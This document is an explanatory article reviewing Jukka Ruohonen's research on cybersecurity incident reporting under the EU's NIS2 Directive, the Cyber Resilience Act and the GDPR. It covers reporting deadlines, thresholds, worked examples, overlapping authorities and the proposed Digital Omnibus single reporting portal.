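# Jukka Ruohonen's research on cybersecurity incident reporting under NIS2 and related EU laws

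## Which incidents must be reported, and by when

Cybersecurity incident reporting is an organisation's duty to tell a public authority when an attack or a failure has harmed its computer systems, or could have. Two EU laws impose the general duty. The NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555) applies to organisations that run critical services such as electricity, water, hospitals and banking. The Cyber Resilience Act, or CRA (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), applies to manufacturers of "products with digital elements", which means nearly all hardware and software. Both laws require a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report later.

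Jukka Ruohonen, an assistant professor at the University of Southern Denmark, has studied these laws since at least 2024. According to his *Internet Policy Review* author profile, his interests are software engineering, cyber security, technology policy and the EU, and he has published nearly eighty peer-reviewed articles. In most of his work on incident reporting he interprets legal texts, so readers can check much of it against those texts.

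### From NIS to NIS2 and the CRA

The EU's first general cybersecurity law was the NIS Directive of 2016, which member states had to write into national law by 9 May 2018. It put a reporting duty on "operators of essential services" in seven sectors (energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure) and on three kinds of digital business (online marketplaces, search engines and cloud providers). Operators had to report only incidents with a significant impact on the continuity of their service. Schmitz-Berndt (2023), in *Defining the reporting threshold for a cybersecurity incident under the NIS Directive*, points out that an incident therefore had to cause some harm before it was reportable. Countries also handled this threshold differently. Luxembourg's regulator defined "significant" sector by sector, Denmark left the definition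 to each sector, and most states offered no further guidance.

Ruohonen describes the older law differently in *A Systematic Literature Review on the NIS2 Directive* (2024), where he says NIS2 widened a directive that treated only energy and transport as critical. That description does not fit NIS, under which banks, hospitals and waterworks already had reporting duties. It appears to fit Council Directive 2008/114/EC on critical infrastructure, whose successor is the Critical Entities Resilience Directive, not NIS2. The error matters a little because it exaggerates how many sectors NIS2 added.

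NIS2 widened the reporting duty mostly by covering more organisations. It added sectors, including waste water and space, and changed how organisations are selected. Under the old system, each state picked its own essential operators. NIS2 instead covers any organisation of a listed type that is medium-sized or larger, and some, such as telecoms providers and top-level domain registries, whatever their size. Schmitz-Berndt cites estimates that the number of organisations under the law would grow between sevenfold and fortyfold. NIS2 divides them into essential entities, broadly the large organisations in the most critical sectors, and important entities, which are the rest. Both have the same duty to report, but authorities inspect essential entities routinely and important ones only when there are signs that they have broken the rules.

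NIS2 entered into force on 16 January 2023 and applied from 18 October 2024, when the old directive lapsed. Because NIS2 is a directive, it applies to companies through national law, so when an operator's duty began depends on when its country passed that law.

The CRA is a regulation, so member states do not have to write it into national law. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, according to ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026). Manufacturers must report severe incidents that affect a product's security and actively exploited vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers are known to be using). Open-source software stewards, the organisations that support the development of free software, must do the same to the extent that they take part in developing the product. The CRA's security requirements for products apply from 11 December 2027, but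 the reporting duty already covers products sold before then. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, though the manufacturer does not have to search its older products for problems.

Organisations send NIS2 reports to the national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or, in some cases, to another competent authority. Article 23(5) of the directive (text on EUR-Lex) requires the CSIRT to respond to an early warning, within 24 hours where possible, with initial feedback and, if the organisation wants it, advice on containing the damage. Every three months, ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, receives anonymised summaries of what organisations in each country have reported under NIS2. ENISA also launched the CRA's Single Reporting Platform. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting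 Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) reported the platform as live in September 2026. A manufacturer files a notification there once, and it reaches both the national CSIRT and ENISA.

### The ladder of events

In *From cyber security incident management to cyber security crisis management* (*Computers & Security*, 2025), Ruohonen, Rindell and Busetti ask what constitutes a cyber security crisis in the EU, what recent laws require of those who handle incidents and crises, and who manages a crisis and how. The study is descriptive policy research. They compare enacted laws and policy documents with the frameworks that incident-response specialists use, and add one invented scenario. They did not collect incident reports or interview anyone. They concede that words like "significant" and "severe" will stay open to interpretation until authorities issue guidance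 or courts rule.

Their main product is a ladder of events, from a blinking alert up to an emergency across several countries.

| Event | What it is | Defined in | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | A signal from an intrusion detection or other monitoring system | No article cited | No duty |
| Near miss | An event that could have compromised data or services but did not | NIS2, Art. 6(5) | Voluntary (NIS2, Art. 30; CRA, Art. 15(2)) |
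| Incident | An event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services | NIS2, Art. 6(6) | Voluntary (NIS2, Art. 30) |
| Severe incident | An event that harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect data or services, or that leads, or could lead, to malicious code running | CRA, Art. 14(5) | Mandatory for manufacturers (CRA, Art. 14(3)) |
| Significant incident | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe operational disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others | NIS2, Art. 23(3) | Mandatory for essential and important entities (NIS2, Art. 23(1)) |
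| Large-scale incident | An incident that exceeds one member state's capacity to respond, or has a significant impact on at least two | NIS2, Art. 6(7) | Mandatory by inference |

Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities, which Article 3(42) of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) defines. These are categorized separately from incidents because a vulnerability is a flaw rather than an event.

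"Severe incident" and "significant incident" come from different laws, which apply to different parties, so they are not two levels on a single scale. If a manufacturer's update server spreads malicious code, the manufacturer has a severe incident to report, while a hospital that installs the update may have a significant one.

The paper's table cites Article 14(3) of the CRA for the definition of a severe incident, while its text cites 14(5). The text is right, because 14(3) contains the reporting duty and 14(5) the criteria, as ENISA's factsheet confirms. The paper also cites Article 24 of NIS2 for a provision on open-source organisations, but that article is about certification schemes. The intended reference is probably Article 24 of the CRA.

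Ruohonen and colleagues make two inferences about large-scale incidents, the most serious category. NIS2 contains no separate duty to report them, but the researchers reason that any large-scale incident must also be significant, so someone has to report it anyway. That seems sound in nearly every case. The authorities must still decide whether an incident is large-scale, because no single operator can tell whether a whole country's capacity to respond has run out. The researchers also equate large-scale incidents with cyber security crises. Their better evidence for this is a 2025 European Commission proposal on crisis management. They also cite recital 69 of NIS2, according to which large-scale incidents "may escalate and turn into fully-fledged crises", but that wording counts against them because something that may turn into a crisis is not one yet.

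### Twenty Danish companies and no crisis

The test case is a real attack from 2023, when attackers broke into more than twenty Danish energy companies through a flaw in a firewall product. The companies had not installed an available update. SektorCERT, a non-profit response team made up of Danish infrastructure companies and operators, investigated. The national authority, the Centre for Cyber Security, raised the threat level for the energy sector to "very high".

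Ruohonen and colleagues place incidents on seven levels: individual, organisational, sectoral, regional, national, supranational and international. The Danish attacks reached three or four of these levels, so the researchers class them as a multi-level incident. The attacks were still not a crisis in the EU sense. The researchers do not apply each part of that definition, but nothing in their account suggests that Denmark could no longer cope or that a second member state suffered a significant impact.

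The definition of a large-scale incident does not depend on the number of victims. An attack on a single company could qualify if the company supplied two countries, while an attack on two hundred companies might not. In a hypothetical scenario from the research, hackers disrupt the electricity grid that the Nordic countries share, cutting power to two regions of one country and part of Lithuania. The operators restore supply within about eight hours, but the event still meets the definition.

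The authors also claim that the CRA's requirement for security updates, preferably automatic ones, would have prevented the Danish attacks. The case doesn't support so strong a claim, because they do not know why the companies had left their firewalls unpatched, and an operator that postpones updates on purpose may well switch off automatic ones.

### The clock

Article 23(4) of NIS2 sets out the steps for reporting a significant incident. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of it, the organisation must send an early warning. This can be short, but should indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the effects could cross a border. The organisation must send an incident notification within 72 hours of becoming aware of the incident (not 72 hours after the warning). The notification gives a first assessment of severity and impact and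 any available indicators of compromise, which are technical traces that help other defenders recognise the same attack. The CSIRT may ask for an intermediate report on the current status. The final report describes the incident in detail, including the type of threat or root cause, the countermeasures and any cross-border impact. The hour limits are maximums, because the organisation must report "without undue delay".

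Ruohonen and colleagues give the same sequence and treat the deadlines in NIS2 and the CRA as roughly alike. This is fair as a sketch, but an operator who relied on it would make several mistakes.

The paper says the final report is due "within a month" but does not state when the month starts. Under NIS2, it starts when the organisation submits its 72-hour notification. The CRA uses the same starting point for severe incidents. The paper also omits the NIS2 rule for incidents that are still going on when the month ends. In that case, the organisation files a progress report instead, and the final report is due one month after it has finished handling the incident.

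It also leaves out trust service providers, the companies behind electronic signatures and similar proofs of identity. When an incident affects their trust services, they must submit the full notification within 24 hours instead of 72.

The largest discrepancy is in the deadline for the CRA's final report on an actively exploited vulnerability. The authors put it at "no later than fourteen days", but ENISA's factsheet counts the 14 days from when a corrective measure, such as a patch, is available. Under ENISA's count, a manufacturer that needs three months to write the patch has three months and two weeks to submit the report. Under the paper's version, the report could fall due before the manufacturer had a fix to describe.

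Towards the end of the paper, the authors also remark that neither NIS2 nor the other laws specify what organisations should report. Taken literally, that conflicts with Article 23(4), which lists the contents of each report, and with the authors' own summary of the list. Presumably they mean that the laws don't set a common format. The directive allows the Commission to set one but does not require it to.

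Staff have to prepare these reports while they are responding to an attack. Under Recital 102, member states should ensure that reporting does not pull staff away from handling the incident. *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026), an industry case study that sorts NIS2's provisions into tasks for organisations and tasks for states, lists this among the tasks for states, so it is of little use to an operator in the first 24 hours.

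### A worked example under NIS2

A hypothetical water company is large enough for NIS2 to apply. At 02:10 on Monday 1 June 2026, ransomware, software that encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment for the key, starts to spread through its servers. At 06:40 a technician finds locked screens. By 08:00 the duty manager has found that staff cannot reach the system that controls the pumping stations, and concludes that severe disruption is possible. The company is now aware of a significant incident, so the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines both run from this point.

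The early warning is due by 08:00 on Tuesday. The company sends it at 15:00 on Monday, saying that it suspects a crime and has seen no sign of effects abroad. The CSIRT should reply by 15:00 on Tuesday, where possible. If customers are likely to notice the incident, the company must also tell them without undue delay.

The incident notification is due by 08:00 on Thursday 4 June. The company files it at 16:00 on Wednesday, with a first estimate of the damage and the traces its technicians have found. On 12 June the CSIRT asks for an update, which the company provides.

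The final report is due on 3 July, one month after the company sent its notification. Counting from the moment of awareness would give 1 July. If the company is still rebuilding its servers on 3 July, it files a progress report then and the final report within one month of finishing the work. If it finishes on 20 July, the final report is due by 20 August.

The 08:00 starting point in this timetable is open to dispute because Article 23 does not define "becoming aware". A strict regulator might start the clock at 06:40, when the technician saw the screens. Recital 101 favours the later time because it refers to an initial assessment by the organisation itself. A careful company would still count from 06:40, which gives it only 80 minutes less to report.

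### How likely must the harm be?

If staff had switched the pumps to manual control within minutes and no tap had run dry, the company would probably still have to report the incident, because Article 23(3) also covers an incident that "is capable of causing" severe disruption. Ruohonen and colleagues object that operators cannot use this wording to separate significant incidents from those that merely carried some probability of harm, and they write that no guidance on the point is available.

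The paper's complaint that there is no guidance is wrong for part of the economy. Article 23(11) required the Commission to specify, by 17 October 2024, when an incident counts as significant for a list of digital businesses: cloud and data centre providers, domain name services, managed service providers, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and a few others. The Commission did so in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690, dated the same day. The paper cites ENISA's guidance on this regulation a few lines below its complaint. For an energy company, a hospital or the water company above, the directive permits such rules without requiring them, and here the complaint has merit. Recital 101 offers some indicators, including how far the service has stopped working, for how long and for how many people. These help to judge whether a disruption is severe, but not how probable it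 has to be.

Schmitz-Berndt agrees that the directive gives no guidance on potential harm, but still favours the wording. Under the old law, she argues, an operator could always claim that it was still working out whether the harm had become significant, and the new wording removes that excuse. In her account of the negotiations, the Commission proposed that organisations report significant cyber threats as well as incidents with the potential to cause harm. The European Parliament wanted to keep reporting limited to actual harm, arguing that anything more was "unrealistic" and would overwhelm the authorities with notifications. The Council kept potential harm but dropped the threats, and its version was largely adopted.

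She can also point to countries that had tried it, such as Germany, which already required reports of incidents that might cause a serious failure. Under the explanatory notes to its law, incidents such as ordinary spam and common malware caught by a virus scanner were not reportable. An incident could count as significant when handling it took extra staff or outside help, and operators were also to consider whether a report might warn others in time. A duty manager can apply those tests but would struggle to apply the text of NIS2 alone.

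Her argument overreaches when she suggests that, once potential harm counts, the mere existence of a vulnerability is enough to trigger the reporting duty. A significant incident must first be an incident, which NIS2 defines as an event compromising data or services. An unexploited flaw has compromised nothing, and the directive defines vulnerabilities separately. Even so, one regulator has taken a similar view under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. After attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, the Bavarian data protection authority held that organisations which had not installed the patch within a week had to notify the authority, whether or not anyone had broken in.

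The reporting threshold is clearer than Ruohonen and colleagues suggest, but harder to apply than Schmitz-Berndt hopes. An operator outside the digital sector can ask whether something was compromised and how bad the result could have been, but the directive does not specify how unlikely a serious result must be before the operator may ignore it.

### Near misses and false alarms

Ruohonen and colleagues describe near misses, which fall below the threshold, as false positives, meaning alerts that never became incidents. In security work, a false positive is normally an alarm about something harmless, such as a file that a scanner wrongly flags. A near miss under NIS2 is a real event that could have caused damage, such as an attack that a firewall blocks, so an alarm about it would be correct. Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025),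 a law firm's annotated copy of the directive, gives the full definition, which covers an event "successfully prevented from materialising or that did not materialise". The paper's quotation stops after "prevented".

A scenario in Ruohonen's research shows why reports of near misses matter. Two water companies in southern Europe report near misses, and the local CSIRT dismisses them as the usual noise from intrusion detection systems. Weeks later, it emerges that the attackers had been trying to exploit the same flaw that was then used to cut power in the north.

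Their practical argument for voluntary reporting still holds, but less strongly. Monitoring systems do produce far more alerts than anyone can read, and most of them are false. But a duty to report near misses would not have covered false alerts. The work would have been in separating them from the blocked attacks, which an organisation has to do anyway if it wants to know who is trying to get in.

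It can still be hard to tell a near miss from a reportable incident. Schmitz-Berndt mentions honeypots, decoy systems that defenders set up to attract intruders and watch them. On her reading, a break-in to a honeypot is an incident because a system has been compromised, even though the decoy is sealed off and holds nothing of value. Whether the owner must report it again depends on what the intrusion was "capable of causing". She would want it reported, because the intruder may next attack an organisation that has no decoy.

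## Overlapping laws and authorities

One attack can trigger reporting duties under several EU laws, each with its own authority and deadline. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *EU proposes single-entry point for cyber incident reporting*, describes this as a common problem for organisations. Ruohonen treats it as part of a larger problem he calls policy incoherency, in which laws, authorities or national versions of a law fit together badly. He argues this most directly in *The Incoherency Risk in the EU's New Cyber Security Policies* (2024), a short paper about four policies.

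### Vertical and horizontal incoherency

Vertical incoherency is a mismatch between the EU and its member states. A national law may depart from the directive it implements, or the division of tasks between an EU agency and a national one may be unsettled. Horizontal incoherency is a mismatch between parties at the same level, such as two countries that implement a directive differently, two authorities in one country, or two EU bodies. The categories overlap. If Denmark and Italy implement NIS2 differently, the mismatch between them is horizontal, but if one country's law also departs from the directive, that is a vertical mismatch.

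Of the four policies, NIS2 and the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive were already law when Ruohonen wrote. The CER Directive makes operators of critical services prepare for disruptions such as natural disasters and report serious ones. The CRA and the Cyber Solidarity Act, a plan for shared threat-monitoring centres and a reserve of emergency responders, were still proposals. Both have since become law, with some changes. Under the draft CRA, manufacturers would have reported exploited flaws to ENISA, which would then have told the national CSIRTs, whereas under the final law one notification reaches both.

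Ruohonen lists nine groups of potential problems, several of which affect reporting. The best supported is that countries will implement the directives differently, as they did with the reporting threshold under the old NIS Directive. In May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to 19 member states that had not notified it of full national implementation of NIS2. Late implementation doesn't necessarily mean that national laws will differ, but it could leave a company working in three countries with the reporting duty in force in only one.

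Ruohonen also expects friction between authorities. Data protection authorities, cyber security authorities and the police are usually separate bodies, and a data breach may involve all three. He gives no case in which this delayed a response. Under Article 35 of NIS2, a cyber security supervisor must tell the data protection authority if it finds that an organisation's failings could entail a notifiable data breach. The organisation still has to file its own notification.

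Ruohonen's concern that countries might keep mismatched lists of critical organisations under CER and NIS2 is weaker, because under Article 2(3) of NIS2, any organisation that a state identifies as critical under CER automatically falls under NIS2, whatever its size. NIS2 also covers many organisations that CER does not.

Ruohonen also thinks that EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, may duplicate the older network of CSIRTs. NIS2 established EU-CyCLONe, which brings together the national authorities that manage cyber crises. The two networks' formal roles differ, because the CSIRTs exchange technical information while EU-CyCLONe coordinates the management of large-scale incidents and supports political decisions. Duplication could still arise in a small country where the same few people serve in both networks, but this is a guess that the paper does not test.

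Ruohonen raises two concerns about information sharing. He cites a European Court of Auditors report that found EU agencies share cyber security information poorly among themselves. He also describes member states' fears that details of exploited flaws, once sent to ENISA, would spread too widely. He adds that none of the four policies sets clear barriers between agencies, and that Europol's cybercrime centre and the EU's intelligence unit may have an incentive to turn such flaws into attack tools, though he offers no evidence that either has done so. Easier sharing would help with the first concern but worsen the second.

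Ruohonen calls the paper an evaluation in the abstract, but in the text he describes it as an interpretive reflection and says a real evaluation must wait until countries have applied the laws for some time. He accepts that the problems he lists may never occur and expects the four policies to strengthen the EU's security considerably.

### Later studies of the overlap

*A Systematic Literature Review on the NIS2 Directive* covers 37 peer-reviewed publications in English that discuss the directive in more than three sentences. Ruohonen found them by searching the databases of six scientific publishers. For the argument that complexity and fragmentation have increased, he cites two of these publications by other people and one of his own, from 2024.

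He cites one publication that argues the reporting duties in NIS2 and the CRA should be synchronised as far as possible. Eight of the 37 publications discussed NIS2 together with the CRA, five with CER, and only three with the GDPR, even though the GDPR applies whenever an attack exposes personal data. Many listed other laws without analysing them. He found no practical evaluations of NIS2 because it was too new, so the review shows that some researchers consider the rules fragmented but can't show whether they are right.

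Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kang (2025), in *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR*, compared two laws directly. They imagined a product that already complies with the GDPR and asked what the CRA would add. The requirements overlap in five areas:

- confidentiality, integrity and availability
- data minimisation (collecting only what a purpose requires)
- traceability
- data erasure
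- security testing

Ruohonen's research sorts the new requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) into seven groups. Manufacturers must ship products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and must usually provide security patches for at least five years. They must reduce the ways attackers can get into a product and limit the damage from exploits. They must also keep a list of the product's components, called a software bill of materials, and have a policy for handling vulnerabilities that outsiders report.

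The mapping covers only the CRA's "essential requirements" in Annex I, not the reporting duties in Article 14. It still helps explain why overlap matters more in reporting than in product design. A product that logs access to personal data to comply with one law largely meets the other's requirement too, but two notifications about the same attack require separate work, and the same staff may have to do both in the same three days. Some of the product rules do make reporting easier. Without access logs, for instance, a hospital may be unable to say whose records an intruder copied.

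A third study concerns the meaning of risk. Ruohonen, Nielsen and Skórczynski (2025), in *Risks and Compliance with the EU's Core Cyber Security Legislation*, examined selected provisions of five acts: NIS2, CER, the CRA, the GDPR and the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which deals with ENISA and security certification. They used six dimensions to classify how each act treats risk:

- whether it focuses on threats, on assets or on technical systems
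- whether it covers only man-made risks
- whether it treats risk as probability multiplied by impact
- whether it accepts that some risk will remain
- whether it concerns technical, organisational, human or national security
- whether it applies to developing a product, to operating it, or to both

They also collected qualifying words, such as "significant", that tighten or relax a duty. They left out case law.

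Ruohonen and colleagues conclude that the newer laws have extended the EU's risk-based approach and that complexity and the burden of compliance have grown. Legal texts can support the claim about complexity, but the burden consists of hours and money, which the researchers did not measure.

They also acknowledge that some divergence between the laws may be desirable. The GDPR protects people, while NIS2 is mainly meant to keep services running. If forty psychiatric records leak from a hospital but every ward keeps working, the hospital almost certainly has to notify the data protection authority, but may be unsure whether NIS2 applies. A failure of the heating controls could close the operating theatres without exposing any records. A single threshold for both laws would exclude one of these cases or include many trivial ones.

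### One attack under three laws

Suppose attackers exploit an unknown flaw in file-transfer software that a hospital runs on its own servers, disrupt the hospital's services and copy patient records. Whether the Cyber Resilience Act applies depends on the product. It would not apply if the flaw were in an infusion pump, because it excludes medical devices, which have their own law.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom | By when |
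|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Art. 23 | Hospital | The significant incident, including its severity, impact and technical traces | National CSIRT or competent authority | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report one month after the notification |
| GDPR, Art. 33 | Hospital | The personal data breach, including the rough number of people and records, the likely consequences and the response | Data protection authority | 72 hours, where feasible |
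| GDPR, Art. 34 | Hospital | The breach in plain language, if the risk to patients is high | Patients | Without undue delay |
| CRA, Art. 14 | Manufacturer | The actively exploited vulnerability, the nature of the exploit and any remedies | A national CSIRT and ENISA, through the Single Reporting Platform | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report 14 days after a fix is available |
| CRA, Art. 14(8) | Manufacturer | The flaw and what users can do about it | Affected users and, where appropriate, all users | No limit in hours |

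Under the GDPR, the hospital must notify the authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It may supply the details in stages, and it must explain why if it misses the 72-hour deadline. An outside company that processes the records for the hospital must tell it about a breach without undue delay. The hospital does not have to contact patients individually if it had encrypted the data so that the thieves cannot read them.

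The NIS2 and GDPR reporting periods can start at different times. Suppose technicians find the intruders and recognise a significant incident on Monday at 09:00, but don't establish that patient data were affected until Wednesday at 09:00. The NIS2 early warning is due on Tuesday at 09:00 and the notification on Thursday at 09:00. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, the GDPR period starts once an organisation is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. On that reading, the GDPR notification is due on Saturday at 09:00. If the attackers had also locked the records on Monday, the GDPR period would probably have started then, because losing access to personal data can itself be a breach.

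The manufacturer's deadlines start when it learns of the exploitation, and none of the three laws obliges the hospital to inform the manufacturer. If the manufacturer first hears of the exploitation from a security researcher ten days later, it can send its early warning on the eleventh day and still be on time. The report also goes to the CSIRT of the country where the manufacturer has its main EU establishment, which may not be the hospital's country.

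### Where reports go next

In their paper on crisis management, Ruohonen and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether a manufacturer's report ever reaches the operators who use the product. The CRA partly addresses this. Article 14(8) requires the manufacturer to inform affected users directly, and if it fails to do so in time, the CSIRT may inform them instead. Under Article 16, the CSIRT that receives the report must also pass it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available, but may delay doing so on security grounds in exceptional cases.

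A second hospital with the same software should therefore get a warning, but the law sets no deadline in hours. A manufacturer that sells through resellers may not know who its users are. The reporting duty has applied only since September 2026, so there is little experience with it.

Ruohonen and colleagues also doubt that reports will travel quickly enough through EU crisis bodies such as EU-CyCLONe. They have some evidence from before NIS2, as a 2020 Commission assessment found that countries shared information ad hoc and lacked a joint picture of what was happening. NIS2 sets limits in hours mainly for the organisations that report. When an incident affects other countries, Article 23(6) requires the national authorities to inform those countries and ENISA "without undue delay", but doesn't set a limit in hours. The hospital could therefore meet its 24-hour deadline and the national authority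 could still be slow to pass on its warning. How long these later steps would take is unknown because, as the researchers say, Europe has not yet had a truly large-scale cyber security crisis.

### From one EU portal to 27 national ones

The Commission's main response to the overlap is the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. The Commission presented it on 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The package included a single online portal, run by ENISA, where an organisation could meet several reporting duties with one submission. In *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*, the law firm Taylor Wessing lists six laws the plan would affect: NIS2, the GDPR, the CRA, CER, the DORA regulation for the financial sector, and the eIDAS regulation on electronic identification and trust services.

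France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to moving incident reporting to the EU level. Their informal position paper from March, *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), argued that national CSIRTs help victims as well as collecting their reports, and that the move would damage trust built up over years. The governments also pointed out that most organisations operate in only one or a few member states. They warned that a central store of incident reports from 27 countries would be a tempting target and a single point of failure.

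The argument about trust is less persuasive than it sounds. As the law firm Kennedys explains in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the portal would forward each NIS2 report to the same national authorities that receive it now. Reports might arrive later if forwarding were slow or the portal failed. The point about where organisations operate is stronger, since a hospital that operates in only one country would gain about as much from a national portal as from an EU one. The security risk is also real, although the EU has already accepted a similar risk with the CRA platform, which collects reports of exploited flaws, including some with no fix yet.

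The six governments proposed an ENISA website that would explain where, when and how to report, but could not be used to submit reports. The hospital would spend less time looking for this information but would still have to fill in every form. The governments also suggested aligning deadlines, templates and definitions first, which would solve more of the problem.

The member states settled on something in between. Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, had proposed a national entry point in each country and an ENISA information point, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026), a note from 1 June. Each country would decide how to fit its entry point around its existing authorities. CENTR, the association of Europe's national domain registries, complained that some governments were trying to reduce the national entry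 points to information points. It also noted that few countries already had a working entry point.

On 21 October 2026, the Council agreed a negotiating position that keeps the entry points, The Brussels Times reported in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The position also includes the EU information point and provisions for more harmonised and cross-border notification.

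None of this is law yet. Two European Parliament committees published a joint draft report in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Negotiations with the Council can't start until Parliament agrees its own position, which it had not done when the Council announced its mandate. EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, but that now looks unlikely.

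### Common forms, separate decisions

Progress on the reporting forms has been faster. NIS2 lists what each report must contain but sets no common form, so each country could turn the list into different questions. The lack of a common form was probably the real complaint of Ruohonen and colleagues.

The European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026) states that the NIS Cooperation Group, made up of the member states, the Commission and ENISA, adopted common templates for these reports on 26 May 2026. It adds that the Commission plans to make them mandatory for all member states through an implementing act. That would largely settle the complaint for NIS2.

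The hospital would still have to fill in a second form. In *NIS2 and GDPR reporting templates*, the law firm Ropes & Gray reports that the EDPB adopted its own template for data breaches on 10 June, and that the templates make reports' contents more consistent but leave the process unchanged. A single form could collect the basic facts for both authorities, such as when the attack happened and how the hospital responded. It would still need separate parts, because a CSIRT needs technical traces that help other defenders, while a data protection authority needs to know how many patients are affected and what could happen to them.

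A shared European or national portal would not by itself change the reporting thresholds, deadlines or recipients. The hospital would still have to decide separately whether the incident was significant under NIS2 and whether the breach put patients at risk. It would also still answer to two authorities, either of which could ask further questions.

Separate amendments in the Commission's proposal would change the GDPR so that organisations notify the data protection authority only of breaches likely to pose a high risk, and have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Organisations would file fewer notifications, but the GDPR deadline would no longer match the 72-hour deadline in NIS2. A hospital that wanted to report under both laws in one submission would still have to file it within 72 hours, after sending the early warning that NIS2 requires within 24 hours.

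## What has been measured about reporting

Ruohonen's readings of the law raise questions that only data can answer, such as how many incidents organisations report, and how quickly and accurately they do so. A bibliography of his work lists 98 papers from 2015 to November 2025. Many contain measurements of things such as software flaws, malware and GDPR fines, but no title suggests a study of incident notifications. In their crisis management paper, Ruohonen and colleagues leave such a study to later research.

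### The over-reporting hypothesis

One guess in Ruohonen's research is that strict deadlines and penalties for missing them may lead organisations to report "eagerly and possibly incautiously", and that authorities may receive many false positives.

The incentives in NIS2 make this plausible. An essential entity that fails to report risks a fine, and national law must set the maximum fine to at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under Article 23(1), notifying does not in itself increase an organisation's liability. A manager in doubt therefore has a reason to report, but may also fear bad publicity or an inspection and stay silent.

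Testing the guess would first require defining a false positive. If a hospital warns of ransomware and the cause turns out to be a broken disk, there was no attack, though the outage may still be reportable. If a real intrusion does too little damage to count as significant, the report was not required, but NIS2 allows organisations to report such incidents voluntarily. Organisations also have to send the early warning before they know much, so some warnings ought to turn out wrong. If none did, organisations would probably be waiting too long to send them.

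### Flaws in the EU's vulnerability database

Ruohonen (2026), in *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database*, measured a neighbouring part of the system. NIS2 created the database, a public catalogue of software flaws that ENISA runs. He asked four questions:

- how severe the actively exploited vulnerabilities in the database are
- how high they score on a standard estimate of the probability of exploitation
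- which national CSIRTs have coordinated vulnerabilities, and how active ENISA has been
- how severe the coordinated vulnerabilities are, and whether their scores differ from those of the exploited ones

Coordinating a vulnerability means acting as go-between for the person who found the flaw and the manufacturer who has to fix it.

The data covered 1,510 actively exploited vulnerabilities and 1,291 coordinated ones. (The paper gives the download date as 15 December 2026, but Ruohonen wrote the paper ten months before that, so he presumably means 2025.) The exploited vulnerabilities had median severity scores well above 8 on a ten-point scale. Their median estimated probability of exploitation within 30 days was 73%, and the mean was 56%. The coordinated vulnerabilities scored lower on both severity and probability of exploitation.

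Ruohonen tentatively takes the high probabilities as a sign that the estimates have merit. They are weak evidence, because he collected the scores after attackers had exploited the flaws, in some cases years after. He leaves open whether the scores can predict which flaws attackers will exploit.

The results on coordination are more informative about how authorities work. Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, had handled more vulnerabilities than all the other national authorities combined. Poland came second, Finland and Slovakia had handled a few, and the remaining countries none. Ruohonen gives ENISA's share as about 2.1% of everything in the database, but he analysed only the two groups, so he probably means 2.1% of the coordinated vulnerabilities, or about 27.

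No vulnerability appeared in both groups. Ruohonen infers that European authorities have not been active in checking whether attackers are exploiting the flaws they handle. The lack of overlap could also mean that coordination worked, since it is supposed to get flaws fixed before attackers find them.

The study shows that some national authorities took up one of their new NIS2 tasks much more than others, but it can't show whether organisations report incidents. Its records of exploited flaws are not CRA notifications either, because manufacturers had no duty to report such flaws until September 2026. Many of the records came from large vendors such as Microsoft, or through MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the global numbering system for vulnerabilities. The study could still serve as a baseline for measuring what the CRA changes.

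### Eight Finnish cases

*Crisis Communication in the Face of Data Breaches* (Ruohonen, Hjerppe and Kortesuo, 2024) examines what organisations do after a breach. It compares eight Finnish cases from 2015 to 2024, chosen to include both successes and failures, and uses news articles, press releases and official statements to trace how each crisis unfolded.

The worst case was Vastaamo, a psychotherapy company whose patients were blackmailed with their own records. Its managers had concealed earlier breaches, and the company received a GDPR fine of just over €600,000, partly for failing to notify the data protection authority and the patients. At the other extreme, the news agency STT announced a ransomware attack a day after detecting it and notified the data protection authority, the CSIRT and the police. STT later won a national award for its openness.

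The researchers found that most of the organisations had notified the authorities as required, and they call notification a critical factor in successful crisis communication. Because they picked the cases for their outcomes, the finding does not show how common notification is among Finnish organisations in general. The claim about success also depends heavily on the Vastaamo case. The city of Helsinki notified the authorities after a breach of about 150,000 records but still faced fierce criticism. It had presented itself as the victim and did not apologise.

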